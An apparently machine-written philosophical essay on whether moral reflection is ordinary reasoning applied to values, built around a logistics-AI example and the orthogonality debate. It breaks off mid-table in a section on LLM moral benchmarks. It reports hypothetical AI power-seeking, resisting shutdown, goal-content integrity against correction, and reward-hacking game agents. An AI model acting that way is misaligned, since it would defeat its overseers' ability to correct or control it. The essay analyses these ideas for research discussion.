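# Is moral reflection general reasoning applied to values, or a separate faculty?

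## What moral reflection consists of and what is in dispute

Moral reflection is the examination, and possible revision, of one's own goals and values on moral grounds. People do this when they ask whether a career is worth the strain on their family, or whether a rule they grew up with is cruel. People have long disagreed about what moral reflection requires, and the question now has practical importance because engineers are building AI systems that plan well. On the general-reasoning view, moral reflection is the same reasoning that people use for planning and science, applied to values, so a mind good enough at planning could also examine its own goals. On the separate-faculty view, moral reflection depends on something that general reasoning does not supply, so a system could become an excellent planner without acquiring it.

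Suppose a company has an AI system run its logistics, with the single target of delivering 98 percent of parcels within a day of the order. The system plans routes, draws up drivers' shifts and bargains with carriers. It finds that long night shifts make the target easiest to meet, but that drivers on those shifts crash more often. It may well calculate how many parcels each crash delays and shorten the shifts a little for that reason, which is still planning. Moral reflection would begin if the system considered whether the delivery target is worth the injuries and were open to concluding that it is not.

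### Five steps

Between the crash reports and a changed target lie at least five pieces of work.

The system has to notice that there is a moral question. It receives crash reports as lost hours and insurance costs, with nothing to mark them as morally significant. The psychologist Daniel Lapsley likewise argues that people begin deliberating by trying to interpret the situation, and that real quandaries rarely have the neat structure of hypothetical dilemmas.

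Moral reflection needs moral inputs, which are premises or responses that determine what matters and roughly how much. Examples are that an injury to a driver is bad, that it is worse than a late parcel, and that a promise to a customer has some weight. A crash rate is not a moral input, because a system could forecast it precisely and still have no reason to prefer fewer crashes.

It has to reason from those inputs to a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes such reasoning as typically an agent's own practical reasoning about what they morally ought to do. Here that would mean comparing the harm with the good the deliveries do, and looking for a target that does less damage. The reasoning may also revise the inputs, as when people adjust particular judgments and general principles to each other until they fit, a state philosophers call reflective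 equilibrium.

The conclusion then has to affect what the system does. The system could conclude that the target is not worth the injuries and still schedule night shifts as before.

Finally, the target itself has to change, and conduct has to change with it. This can fail even when the motive is present, for instance because the target is set in software that the system cannot edit. Similarly, a person may decide that status is not worth chasing and sincerely want to stop caring about it, but still care.

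The steps need not happen one at a time or in this order; a system might notice the moral question only because the injuries already moved it. Separating them is useful because each can fail while the others work. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) give a comparable list of what could stop a highly intelligent agent from developing an ethics. The agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or it might be able to and not do so. It might reflect but never revise its goals, or revise them and still not act. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes complete the whole process. This is true and proves that at least one kind of mind can, but it leaves open which features of that mind make it possible.

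The division also separates three abilities that are easy to confuse. Moral knowledge is the ability to say what people commonly consider right or wrong and which facts matter morally, and it belongs mostly to the input step. Moral reasoning is identifying and weighing moral considerations and drawing a conclusion from them. Reflective moral competence requires all five steps. An agent that has it notices that its own goals raise a moral question, examines them well, revises them and acts accordingly. The logistics system might know that most people think it wrong to exhaust drivers, and might argue the matter well when asked, but still lack reflective moral competence because it never raises a moral question about its own target.

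### A precedent in moral psychology

Psychologists have long divided human moral behaviour in a similar way. In 1983 the psychologist James Rest defined four capacities that give rise to it. Bebeau (2008), in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, calls them sensitivity, reasoning, motivation and implementation, though other writers call the second judgment and the last character. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* defines sensitivity as recognising that a moral problem exists and understanding the chain of causes that leads to harm. Judgment is deciding which action is most justifiable, motivation is the degree of commitment to that action, and character is carrying it out and persisting.

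Bebeau, who teaches ethics to future dentists, concludes that a professional failing can come from a weakness in any one of the four. Someone with a fully formed sense of professional duty may still miss a moral problem, or see it and fail to respond effectively. Bebeau also points out that people can conform to a profession's norms without ever consciously deciding to follow them. The same is true of machines. The logistics system would treat its drivers decently without any moral reflection if the company's engineers had put a fixed cap on shift lengths.

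Rest's research group spent 25 years measuring moral judgment with the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people rate and rank the considerations that bear on a written dilemma. In their review of that work, *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) stated that the psychology of morality contains many variables besides those the test can measure. An obvious one is whether people would notice a dilemma for themselves, which the test doesn't measure because it presents the dilemma to them. The psychologist Robert Sternberg gives this early part of the process even more attention in *Cognitive Model of Ethical Reasoning*. Four of the eight steps in his model come before the person looks for an ethical rule, including deciding that the ethical side of an event matters enough to act on and taking personal responsibility for a solution.

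Rest's model is a precedent for the five steps but does not match them exactly. It has no component for changing a goal, because it explains what someone does in a situation, whereas moral reflection examines the agent's own goals. It also has no separate component for moral inputs, which need their own step here because one form of the separate-faculty view is entirely about them.

### Goals and intelligence

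A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. If punctual delivery is the logistics system's final goal, then a shorter queue at the depot is only a subgoal, and dropping it when it stops helping is ordinary planning. Moral reflection in the full sense examines the final goal itself, which here is punctual delivery.

Much of the dispute about AI depends on two meanings of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to goals that the agent takes as given. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word in roughly this sense, for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". General intelligence is broad cognitive ability of the human kind, and for Müller and Cannon it includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. They illustrate the difference with an army, in which a foot soldier looks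 for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The example supports them less than it seems to, because the general who gives up the battle changes only a subgoal and still takes the goal of winning the war as given.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence as instrumental, holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..."; in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" can go together with "more or less any final goal". The "more or less" allows for some weak constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory for very complex motivations, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom does not infer from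 it that engineers would find it easy to give a powerful system whatever goal they chose.

The orthogonality thesis differs from the separate-faculty view. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, stresses that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. Someone may accept it and still expect a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellectual ability, to write the best ethics papers in existence. Bostrom leaves room for the separate-faculty view without asserting it. He says an agent might plan impeccably while "lacking some other faculty" that a full grasp of moral facts requires.

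### Which steps the two views contest

Defenders of the general-reasoning view hold that no step in the sequence requires a special ability. On their account, noticing the moral question means seeing what is relevant, a mind can learn moral inputs as it learns other things, and it will tend to give up a goal once it sees good reason to. Müller and Cannon's argument from general intelligence fits this view. They argue that a mind able to think broadly enough to plan strategically could think more broadly still and consider its own goals.

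A defender of the separate-faculty view can accept that the reasoning step is general reasoning and still object to the general-reasoning account of one or more of the other steps. This objection takes three forms.

| Step | Nearest component in Rest's model | Form of the separate-faculty view that contests it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a moral question | Sensitivity | Framing |
| Supplying moral inputs | Partly sensitivity, partly judgment | Inputs |
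| Reasoning from them | Judgment | None |
| Being moved by the conclusion | Motivation | Motivation |
| Revising the goal | Character, in part | Motivation |

According to the inputs form, reasoning from forecasts of crashes cannot establish that crashes are bad, so that premise must come from elsewhere, perhaps from feeling or a kind of moral perception. The need for outside inputs does little to show that moral reflection is a separate faculty. Astronomy needs inputs from telescopes, and nobody concludes that astronomers reason with a special faculty. The inputs form supports a separate faculty only if moral inputs have an unusual source, for example if only a creature that can feel can get them.

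Dung's position is an example of the motivation form. Dung grants that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, but argues that it might have no motive to change it. The change would look like a loss when judged by its current goal. The logistics system, for example, would expect fewer punctual parcels. A missing motive can also prevent the sequence from starting, because such a system might not want to reflect on its final goal at all.

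The framing form concerns a system that may have the knowledge, the skill and even the motive, but lacks a prompt to see the question as a moral one. Such a system would answer carefully if asked whether the delivery target is worth the injuries, but would never raise the question itself while working on its schedules. Müller and Cannon count the ability to move between narrower and wider frames as a feature of general intelligence. In their example, an adult playing chess with a young child sees that crushing the opponent is not the point and lets the child win. The adult can step outside the game, but a defender of the framing form would want to know why doing so leads the adult to consider the child's enjoyment rather than something else.

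### What "separable" can mean

Two abilities can be separable in several ways. They may run on different mechanisms, such as different brain regions or different circuits in a neural network. They may develop differently, so that one matures in a child, or improves from one generation of AI models to the next, while the other does not. A person or system may lose one and keep the other. It may also be possible to train one without changing the other. AI developers commonly use fine-tuning for this, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller set of examples.

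One of these claims can be true while another is false. Someone can learn Portuguese without getting better at algebra, but we can't infer from this whether the brain has two mechanisms of learning. Abilities with distinct mechanisms may also always grow together because the same experience exercises both. If engineers fine-tuned the logistics system to give injuries no weight, and its routes stayed as good as before, they would have shown that a moral input can be trained separately, but not that the system uses different mechanisms to weigh injuries and plan routes.

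Psychologists who study brain injury call the loss of one ability without another a dissociation. In a single dissociation, a patient fails at one task and performs normally on another. A double dissociation adds a second patient with the reverse pattern. Davies's *Double Dissociation* gives a classic pair of cases. After surgery that removed parts of the temporal lobes, the patient HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, a sign of intact short-term memory. The leading model of the 1960s was consistent with HM's case. In that model, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needed and something more, which HM had lost. After a head injury, the patient KF could recall only the first of two digits, but committed new material to long-term memory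 at a normal level. The model implied that this could not happen, and the balance of support moved towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

HM's case alone was weaker evidence because a single dissociation may only show that one task is harder than the other. Davies quotes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice: a patient who can read common words but not rare ones has probably not lost a separate system for rare words. Similarly, if an AI system plans routes very well but handles moral questions badly, it may be using one ability for both and finding moral questions harder. A system that handled moral questions well but planned badly would make that explanation much less likely.

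An apparent double dissociation between planning and moral reasoning would not always rule out a single ability behind both. For example, a lightly damaged system might score 90 on planning and 50 on moral questions, while a heavily damaged one scores 20 on planning and 40 on moral questions. This looks like a double dissociation because each system does better on a different task. But the first system outscores the second on both tasks, and a single ability could produce these scores if heavy damage reduces planning much more than moral performance. Shallice therefore requires the first patient to do significantly better than the second on one task and significantly worse on the other.

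Even then, Davies argues, the step to separate components is an inference to the best explanation, and other explanations remain possible. Chater gives an example in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, yet nobody has a separate digestive system for each food. Two tasks may share nearly all their machinery and differ in one tiny part each. Planning and moral reflection could be related like this, differing only in some small component that makes harm matter. The separate-faculty view would then be correct, since general reasoning would not be enough by itself, but the addition needed would be small. Chater also warns that damage to a part both tasks normally use may spoil only one of them, if a substitute is good enough for the other. Someone with an injured right hand, for example,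 can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it. A language model may have a substitute of this kind for moral questions, because it can repeat what people usually say about them.

The method also rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI systems. Two that Davies lists are that all uninjured people share the same mental architecture, and that damage can remove components but cannot add new ones. Two models from different companies may have different architectures, so a strength in one and a weakness in the other are poor evidence about either. Fine-tuning can add components as well as remove them. The closest counterpart to HM and KF would be two copies of a single model, each altered differently and tested on planning and moral questions before and after the alteration.

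## The argument that a mind able to plan can also question its goals

The clearest argument that an ability to plan brings an ability to question goals appears in Müller and Cannon's criticism of the standard case that AI could destroy humanity. They reconstruct that case from two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which they shorten to the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together these suggest that an AI nobody can control might have a goal that conflicts with human survival, so AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. The case depends on the orthogonality thesis because a superintelligence that was bound to be ethical would be no threat, unless human extinction were the ethical outcome.

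Müller and Cannon think the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis are both true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans in almost every domain. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence. An argument that changes the meaning of its main term is invalid, because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but this doesn't make the argument valid, because the orthogonality thesis would then apply to only one part of a superintelligence's mind, and the rest might include an ability to question goals.

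A defender could instead keep to one meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon argue that one of the premises then fails.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Singularity claim | Orthogonality thesis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General in one premise, instrumental in the other | True | True | Invalid argument |
| General in both | True | False, because a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them | False premise |
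| Instrumental in both | Doubtful, because such a system could not step outside its assigned problem | True | Doubtful premise |

### Widening the frame

The argument depends mainly on the claim that a purely instrumental intelligence would not be dangerous. AlphaGo and AlphaZero play Go better than any human, and they threaten nobody. A chess program optimises its play on a board of 64 squares and has no information about anything else, not even what the pieces look like. People who warn about AI therefore describe a program that does much more. Müller and Cannon use an example from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in which a computer's goal is to play chess as well as possible. It works out that it would play better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and nobody able to switch it off. It might go on to study its opponents' psychology, or conclude that killing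 everyone is the safest way to keep winning.

To get that far, the computer has to consider things outside the game. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, where a frame is whatever an agent treats as relevant to its problem. In their army comparison, the general does this constantly and the foot soldier never needs to. A dangerous AI would have to resemble the general. But they argue that an agent able to work out what is relevant in ever wider settings should at some point see that its own goal is also open to question. They find no reason for the widening to stop just short of that, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

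Müller and Cannon illustrate the supposed line between accessible and inaccessible thoughts with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved Go program. The standard case for existential risk assumes that four thoughts are accessible to the program: that it could win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery, that it cannot win if someone switches it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would too. Müller and Cannon then list ten thoughts that the same case assumes are inaccessible. These include that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that world domination may involve suffering and violations of rights, that stabbing the opponent hurts and should therefore be avoided, and that some things are more important than winning at Go.

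These ten thoughts differ in kind. A program that could plan a bribe would need a good model of people, which would also let it work out that stabbing hurts them. Müller and Cannon are right that nothing would keep the program from making this forecast. But the thought that the hurt is something to avoid is a moral input, and there may be a line between the two after all. Every thought on the accessible list concerns what would help the program win. Electricity became relevant to Omohundro's chess computer because the computer needs it to play chess, and each further widening of its frame followed what mattered for chess. An agent could widen its frame this way to include the whole universe without ever considering whether chess is worth playing, because its results at chess do not depend on the answer.

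Müller and Cannon would answer that people do question their goals. A human chess player can feel obliged to leave the board for something more important, and someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could come to doubt that it was worthwhile. The central disagreement is over why people can do this. If it is because they are intelligent, a more intelligent machine should question its goals too. But if it is because they already care about things besides chess or sand, their example shows little about a machine that does not.

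### Four ways to block the conclusion

A defender of the standard case has to explain why a superintelligence would not question and change a bad goal. Müller and Cannon consider four explanations: it could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would not revise them, or would not act on the revision. The mathematician Häggström (2021) goes through all four in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

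Häggström argues that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, because humans can, and a system that lacked this human ability would not be a superintelligence. He also argues that it could not revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because in AI theory a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. This definition does not rule out a system that judges its goal not worth pursuing and pursues it anyway. The logistics system from the earlier example could conclude that its delivery target is not worth the injuries to drivers and still schedule the night shifts. Häggström's definition would count this as a failure to revise its goal.

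Häggström is undecided about whether a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals. He says it would think about its subgoals all the time, because choosing them well is part of being intelligent. People seem to benefit from looking at their lives from outside now and then, and they do it more than other animals, so "extrapolating wildly" might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more. But he thinks the answer may depend on how its designers build it.

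He defends the claim that a superintelligence would almost never revise its final goal. His example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing goals. Because it has not changed its goal yet, its criterion is still the number of paperclips, and it will nearly always find that keeping its goal leads to more of them. The logistics system would be in the same position. Suppose it expects to deliver 9,800 of its 10,000 daily parcels on time if it keeps its target, and 9,300 if it rewrites the target to give injuries some weight. Judged by its current target, the rewrite is worse, because 500 fewer parcels would arrive on time each day and any reduction in injuries would not count.

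In one exception Häggström allows, an even more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and makes it an offer. If the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach. The maximiser compares the numbers and rewrites its goal. Häggström's argument is therefore compatible with a machine reflecting on its final goal and replacing it. But the maximiser does this entirely for the sake of paperclips, using ordinary planning and no moral considerations.

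The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not simply see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the paperclip goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. By the same reasoning, anyone who gave up a final goal on moral grounds would never have held it as a final goal, so no case could count against the claim that agents keep their final goals. Häggström admits that there is "a bit of circularity" here, because the reply assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending.

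He also has an answer to the two lists of thoughts. A thought can be "accessible" to an AI in the weaker sense that the AI can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the AI can also conclude that it is true. All ten of the moral thoughts are accessible in the weaker sense, since humans can consider them and a superintelligence can do whatever humans can. In the stronger sense, greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible. For example, it makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. One of the ten thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For an agent that cares only about Go, Häggström argues, "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. If the killing leaves its number of wins unchanged, the utility is zero, so an agent that reasons well would reject the thought as false.

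This depends on reading value words as referring to the agent's own goal. Häggström also considers a case where "negative utility" means less pleasure and more suffering in the world. The program could then work out that killing everyone has negative utility, and would probably respond "Yes, but so what". Its behaviour would change only if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would then have to act on. Häggström doubts that there are such truths but does not rule it out.

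Müller and Cannon anticipated part of this reply. They note that someone could rescue the orthogonality thesis by holding that all goals are equally good, so that there is nothing to discover by reflecting on them. They object that people who warn about AI neither state nor defend this assumption, and that it would prevent them from even discussing whether human extinction is bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical about objective moral truth and yet discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. That is a fair answer for discussions between people, who usually share enough values to argue from. The paperclip maximiser shares none of those values, so there would be no common ground for a discussion with it.

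### Ability and motive

Häggström's criterion argument resembles a general point Bostrom had made. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and regards it as in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as the others keep pursuing the same goal. Dung gives a human comparison. If I want my football team to win, losing that desire would be bad for the goal, because I might join the other side.

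Dung uses this point to give the most direct reply to Müller and Cannon. He grants that a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips could question that goal, but argues that even an excellent answer would give it no reason to change.

Müller and Cannon had considered the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation and thought it raised awkward questions, such as whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous. But Dung's paperclip maximiser has a very strong motive, though not a moral one, which is why it would be dangerous. This leaves open whether a mind can have moral insight without being moved by it. Dung explicitly assumes that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the system already has. Someone who thinks that moral beliefs can motivate on their own will reject that assumption.

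Bostrom tries not to depend on the same assumption. He argues that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Both are possible, but relying on them weakens the reply to Müller and Cannon, because if moral beliefs did move agents, a superintelligence that resisted them would be a special case needing its own explanation.

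Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to examine agents whose basic desires are chosen at random, and found that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational at any moment, because it pursues the goal until the change, and once it stops, the goal is no longer its own.

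In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic argued that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and is giving up a necessary means. This seems right if she judges the future by what she wants now. The author replied that a goal's failure does not matter in a future where the agent no longer has that goal.

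The timing argument would do little to support Müller and Cannon even if it succeeded. Its author says in the same discussion that the paper does not predict that AI systems will change their goals, only that instrumental rationality does not forbid it. The logistics system could adopt a crueller target as freely as a more humane one. Another participant pointed out that an agent that judged each moment by the goals it would have then would want to switch at once to very easy goals. Such an agent would change its goals readily, but not on moral grounds.

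### People do revise their goals

One objection is that people change what they care about, often after thinking about it, and seem no less rational for it. Dung offers two replies. The first is that only basic biological drives count as people's final goals. On this view, nobody revises the goal of breathing or eating, so an AI that never revised its paperclip goal would be no different from us. But that list of final goals is implausibly short. People also care about their children and about justice for their own sake, and moral reflection is mostly about goals like these.

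Dung's other reply is that people and AI systems may differ. Developers train most leading systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a formula called a reward function scores the system's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can train a system to do well on more or less any reward function, including a foolish one. For example, some video-game systems learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game. If the reward function determines a system's final goal, the system did not arrive at that goal by reasoning. Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward function could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs. If only some reward functions would work, intelligence would limit which goals a system could have. The argument also may not apply to systems that learn in other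 ways.

Bostrom accepts that people sometimes change their final goals willingly. Someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will come to love the child for its own sake, even if they do not especially like children now. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to become a person who cares for someone else in this way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which brings the new goal with it. More generally, he says, people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, and those goals may conflict. Häggström treats this human flexibility as a symptom of confusion. He suggests that a superintelligence would have a clear view of what it wants, and that the nearest human equivalent is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. The comparison is odd, because many addicts wish they did not want the drug and judge the craving by other things they care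 about.

That suggests the criterion argument is weakest for an agent with several goals, which can use some of them to judge the rest. The argument works for an agent with one final goal, because such an agent has no other standard to judge the goal by. Müller and Cannon themselves say that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. If the logistics system also had its drivers' welfare as a goal, it would have grounds for thinking that its delivery target was too high, and it would need no new kind of reasoning to reach that conclusion. But it would need to have that goal already, and no one has shown that general reasoning can supply it. The human example is therefore most relevant to AI systems with many, partly conflicting goals, and least relevant to the paperclip maximiser.

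The philosopher Totschnig goes further and rejects the view that an agent can never rationally change its final goal. Totschnig argues that nobody can rule out a fully autonomous AI, meaning one that sets its own goals, but does not claim that anyone could build one today. Such an AI would not necessarily improve morally. In *Existentialist Risk*, Blackman interviewed the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, who argue that an AI with human-like general intelligence would have the intellectual capacity to reject whatever values its makers gave it, good or bad. Müller and Cannon accept a version of this problem. They think a superintelligence might be convinced by some arguments, such as evolutionary ones, that human extinction would be ethically best.

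### How much the critics grant

None of these critics shows that moral reasoning needs a special faculty, and Häggström comes close to denying that it does. He can think of no aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental. This also lets him use "intelligence" in one sense throughout the case for existential risk. On his account, an agent that reflected on its goals would use the same reasoning it uses for everything else. He disagrees with Müller and Cannon about where that reasoning would lead.

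Dung grants nearly as much. The motivation form of the separate-faculty view is modest, because a moral agent would differ from the paperclip maximiser in what it wants, not in how well it thinks. Bostrom's position is compatible with either view.

The critics say much less about how an agent comes to notice a moral question. In Häggström's example, "someone or something" has already prompted the paperclip maximiser to wonder about its goal. Dung says a superintelligence might not want to reflect on its final goals, which again concerns motive. Neither explains what would make an agent raise the question unprompted. Müller and Cannon's account of frame widening does not explain it either if the agent widens its frame only to include what is relevant to its current goal.

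### From "could be" to "are likely to be"

Even if the critics are right that great intelligence could go with a terrible goal, it doesn't follow that the two are likely to go together. Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. We can't infer from either claim how common such agents would be. Similarly, an adult of almost any height could in principle play professional basketball, but a professional player is still likely to be tall.

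The name "orthogonality thesis" encourages people to read the thesis as the stronger claim that an AI's intelligence is no evidence about its goals, because many people use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Developers do not pick goals at random, so arguments about which goals are possible do not support the conclusion that disaster is almost certain. It would be almost certain if AI systems got their goals at random from all conceivable goals, because only a small share of those are compatible with human survival.

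*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the weaker reading of the thesis, that skill at means-ends reasoning "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals, such as human welfare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to treating intelligence and values as independent, which it calls convenient for mathematical modelling but "biologically, psychologically and practically highly unrealistic". These positions are compatible, because intelligence may fail to guarantee good values and still be connected with them in the minds that evolution or engineers actually produce.

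Dung, borrowing an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, notes that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, and names the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. A single exception is enough to show that a brilliant mind can have bad political judgment, but whether the two are likely to go together depends on the whole group. The group is weak evidence here, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and the regime had driven them from their posts, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose it.

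Bostrom does make one claim about likelihood, that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with human-like values. This is a claim about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it. He wrote in 2012, before developers built general-purpose systems by training them on enormous amounts of human writing. It is less clear that simple goals are easier to produce with that method.

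Capable AI systems might tend to have decent goals for several reasons. Almost all developers want systems that people can live with, and will try to train them accordingly. Understanding social behaviour well might also require some real concern for others. The philosopher Peter Railton similarly suggests that sensitivity to moral and non-moral features may develop together during learning. But if developers had simply trained decent goals into their systems, those systems could be capable and well-behaved without ever having examined a goal. A correlation between intelligence and good goals would therefore not be enough to confirm the general-reasoning view. Better evidence would be a system that found moral fault with a goal its training had given it and changed the goal for that reason.

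## Noticing that a question is a moral one

If recognizing a question as a moral one takes a separate faculty, the logistics system might never evaluate whether its delivery target is worth the crashes, because nothing prompts it to. Better reasoning would not help, because the system would only use it to write better schedules. Psychologists have studied the same failure in people.

### Ethical fading

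Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, describe how people can stop seeing the moral side of a decision. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, explain that other prominent concerns, usually connected with the goal at hand, mask the moral ones. People keep their values but don't apply them, because they don't see that the values are relevant to the decision. This is most likely while they are acting. Before a negotiation, people predict that they will behave as they think they should. During it, they ask what makes sense at that moment, and afterwards they remember behaving better than they did.

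The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011) quotes Tenbrunsel on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers recommended postponing the launch, but managers at the contractor went ahead after someone called it a "management decision". Tenbrunsel also reports that more than 94 percent of people who saw a decision as an ethical one behaved ethically, compared with about 44 percent of those who saw the same decision as a business one. This may not show that the framing changed what people did, because someone who had already chosen to act selfishly might prefer to call it a business decision.

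In another experiment, researchers told some participants they would pay a modest fine if they broke an agreement, and told others there was no penalty. Those who faced the fine cheated more. According to *Stumbling into bad behavior*, the fine made people see the decision as financial rather than ethical. The small fine may instead have suggested that breaking the agreement was not very serious, in which case people noticed the moral question but thought it minor.

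Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022), in *It's Just Business*, varied the frame more directly. They split 219 online participants into four groups and showed three of the groups different advertisements from one technology company. The business advertisement promoted a large tablet screen for the workplace, the ethical one showed a woman using technology to help children communicate, and the general one showed people using smartphones socially. The fourth group saw no advertisement. Each participant then divided an imaginary $87 with a recipient who knew only that the sum was between $5 and $90. The recipient had to accept any offer, and participants could lie about the sum.

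| Advertisement | Average misstatement of the sum |
|---|---|
| Business | $15.25 |
| Ethical | $5.76 |
| General | $19.25 |
| None | $16.09 |

People lied less after the moral advertisement, but the business one made no measurable difference compared with the general one or none at all. This is what the framing form predicts, since the participants presumably all knew that lying is wrong. But the money was imaginary, and a film about helping children may have made people feel kinder without making them notice that the question was a moral one. When the researchers used pictures of a stack of money or the Ten Commandments instead, the difference was in the same direction but only marginally significant.

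Another experiment in the series comes closer to isolating the effect of noticing. Before making an offer, some participants wrote about how their decision would affect them, and others about how it would affect both them and the recipient. Among people in a business frame, thinking about the recipient reduced lying, although they learned nothing new from it, since they already knew the recipient would get whatever they left. Among people in an ethical frame, it made no reliable difference, perhaps because they were already thinking about the recipient.

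Tenbrunsel and Messick regard fading as self-deception, an "internal con game". They name four things that make it easier: euphemisms, a gradual slide into worse conduct, mistakes about what caused a harm, and the limits of one's own perspective. If people hide the moral side of a decision from themselves because it is inconvenient, part of the failure is motivational. A reminder should help someone who did not notice the moral side, but someone with a reason to ignore it may find another excuse.

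### Finding what matters in a story

Most tests of AI moral ability give a model a tidy dilemma in which much of what is morally relevant has already been picked out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much this helps. They tested six language models from 2024 and early 2025, which are old by current standards, on five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them by importance, giving reasons why each one matters, combining the reasons into a judgment, and recognising what further information would be useful.

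The first experiment used 12 published scenarios in which the moral features are easy to see. In one, a reviewer called Emma finds that a product may harm its users, and the stated question is whether she should criticise it publicly or stay silent to keep on good terms with the company. For the human comparison, 22 members of the public answered three scenarios each. Kilov and colleagues selected the best human answer to each scenario, and 590 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each ability.

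For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant features with irrelevant detail. An independent expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12. In one story, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The story mentions the warm weather, a passing train, barking dogs, and three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him. Ethan rejects the home and tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him to keep it to himself. Twelve professional philosophers and another 22 members of the public answered these stories, and the researchers used answers from nine of the philosophers. This time 586 people judged the pairs.

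Kilov and colleagues converted the judgments into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors by the results of paired contests. They fixed the public's score at zero, so an AI model with a score of *s* should beat the public's answer with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>). A score of 0.33 means winning about 58 percent of comparisons, and −0.35 means winning about 41 percent. The table lists the statistically significant differences from the public.

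| Ability | Published scenarios | New stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying moral features | GPT-4o 0.33, o1 0.24, DeepSeek V3 0.17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.14 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.35, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21, DeepSeek V3 −0.14 |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o 0.28, o1 0.25, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.18 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.34, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.17 |
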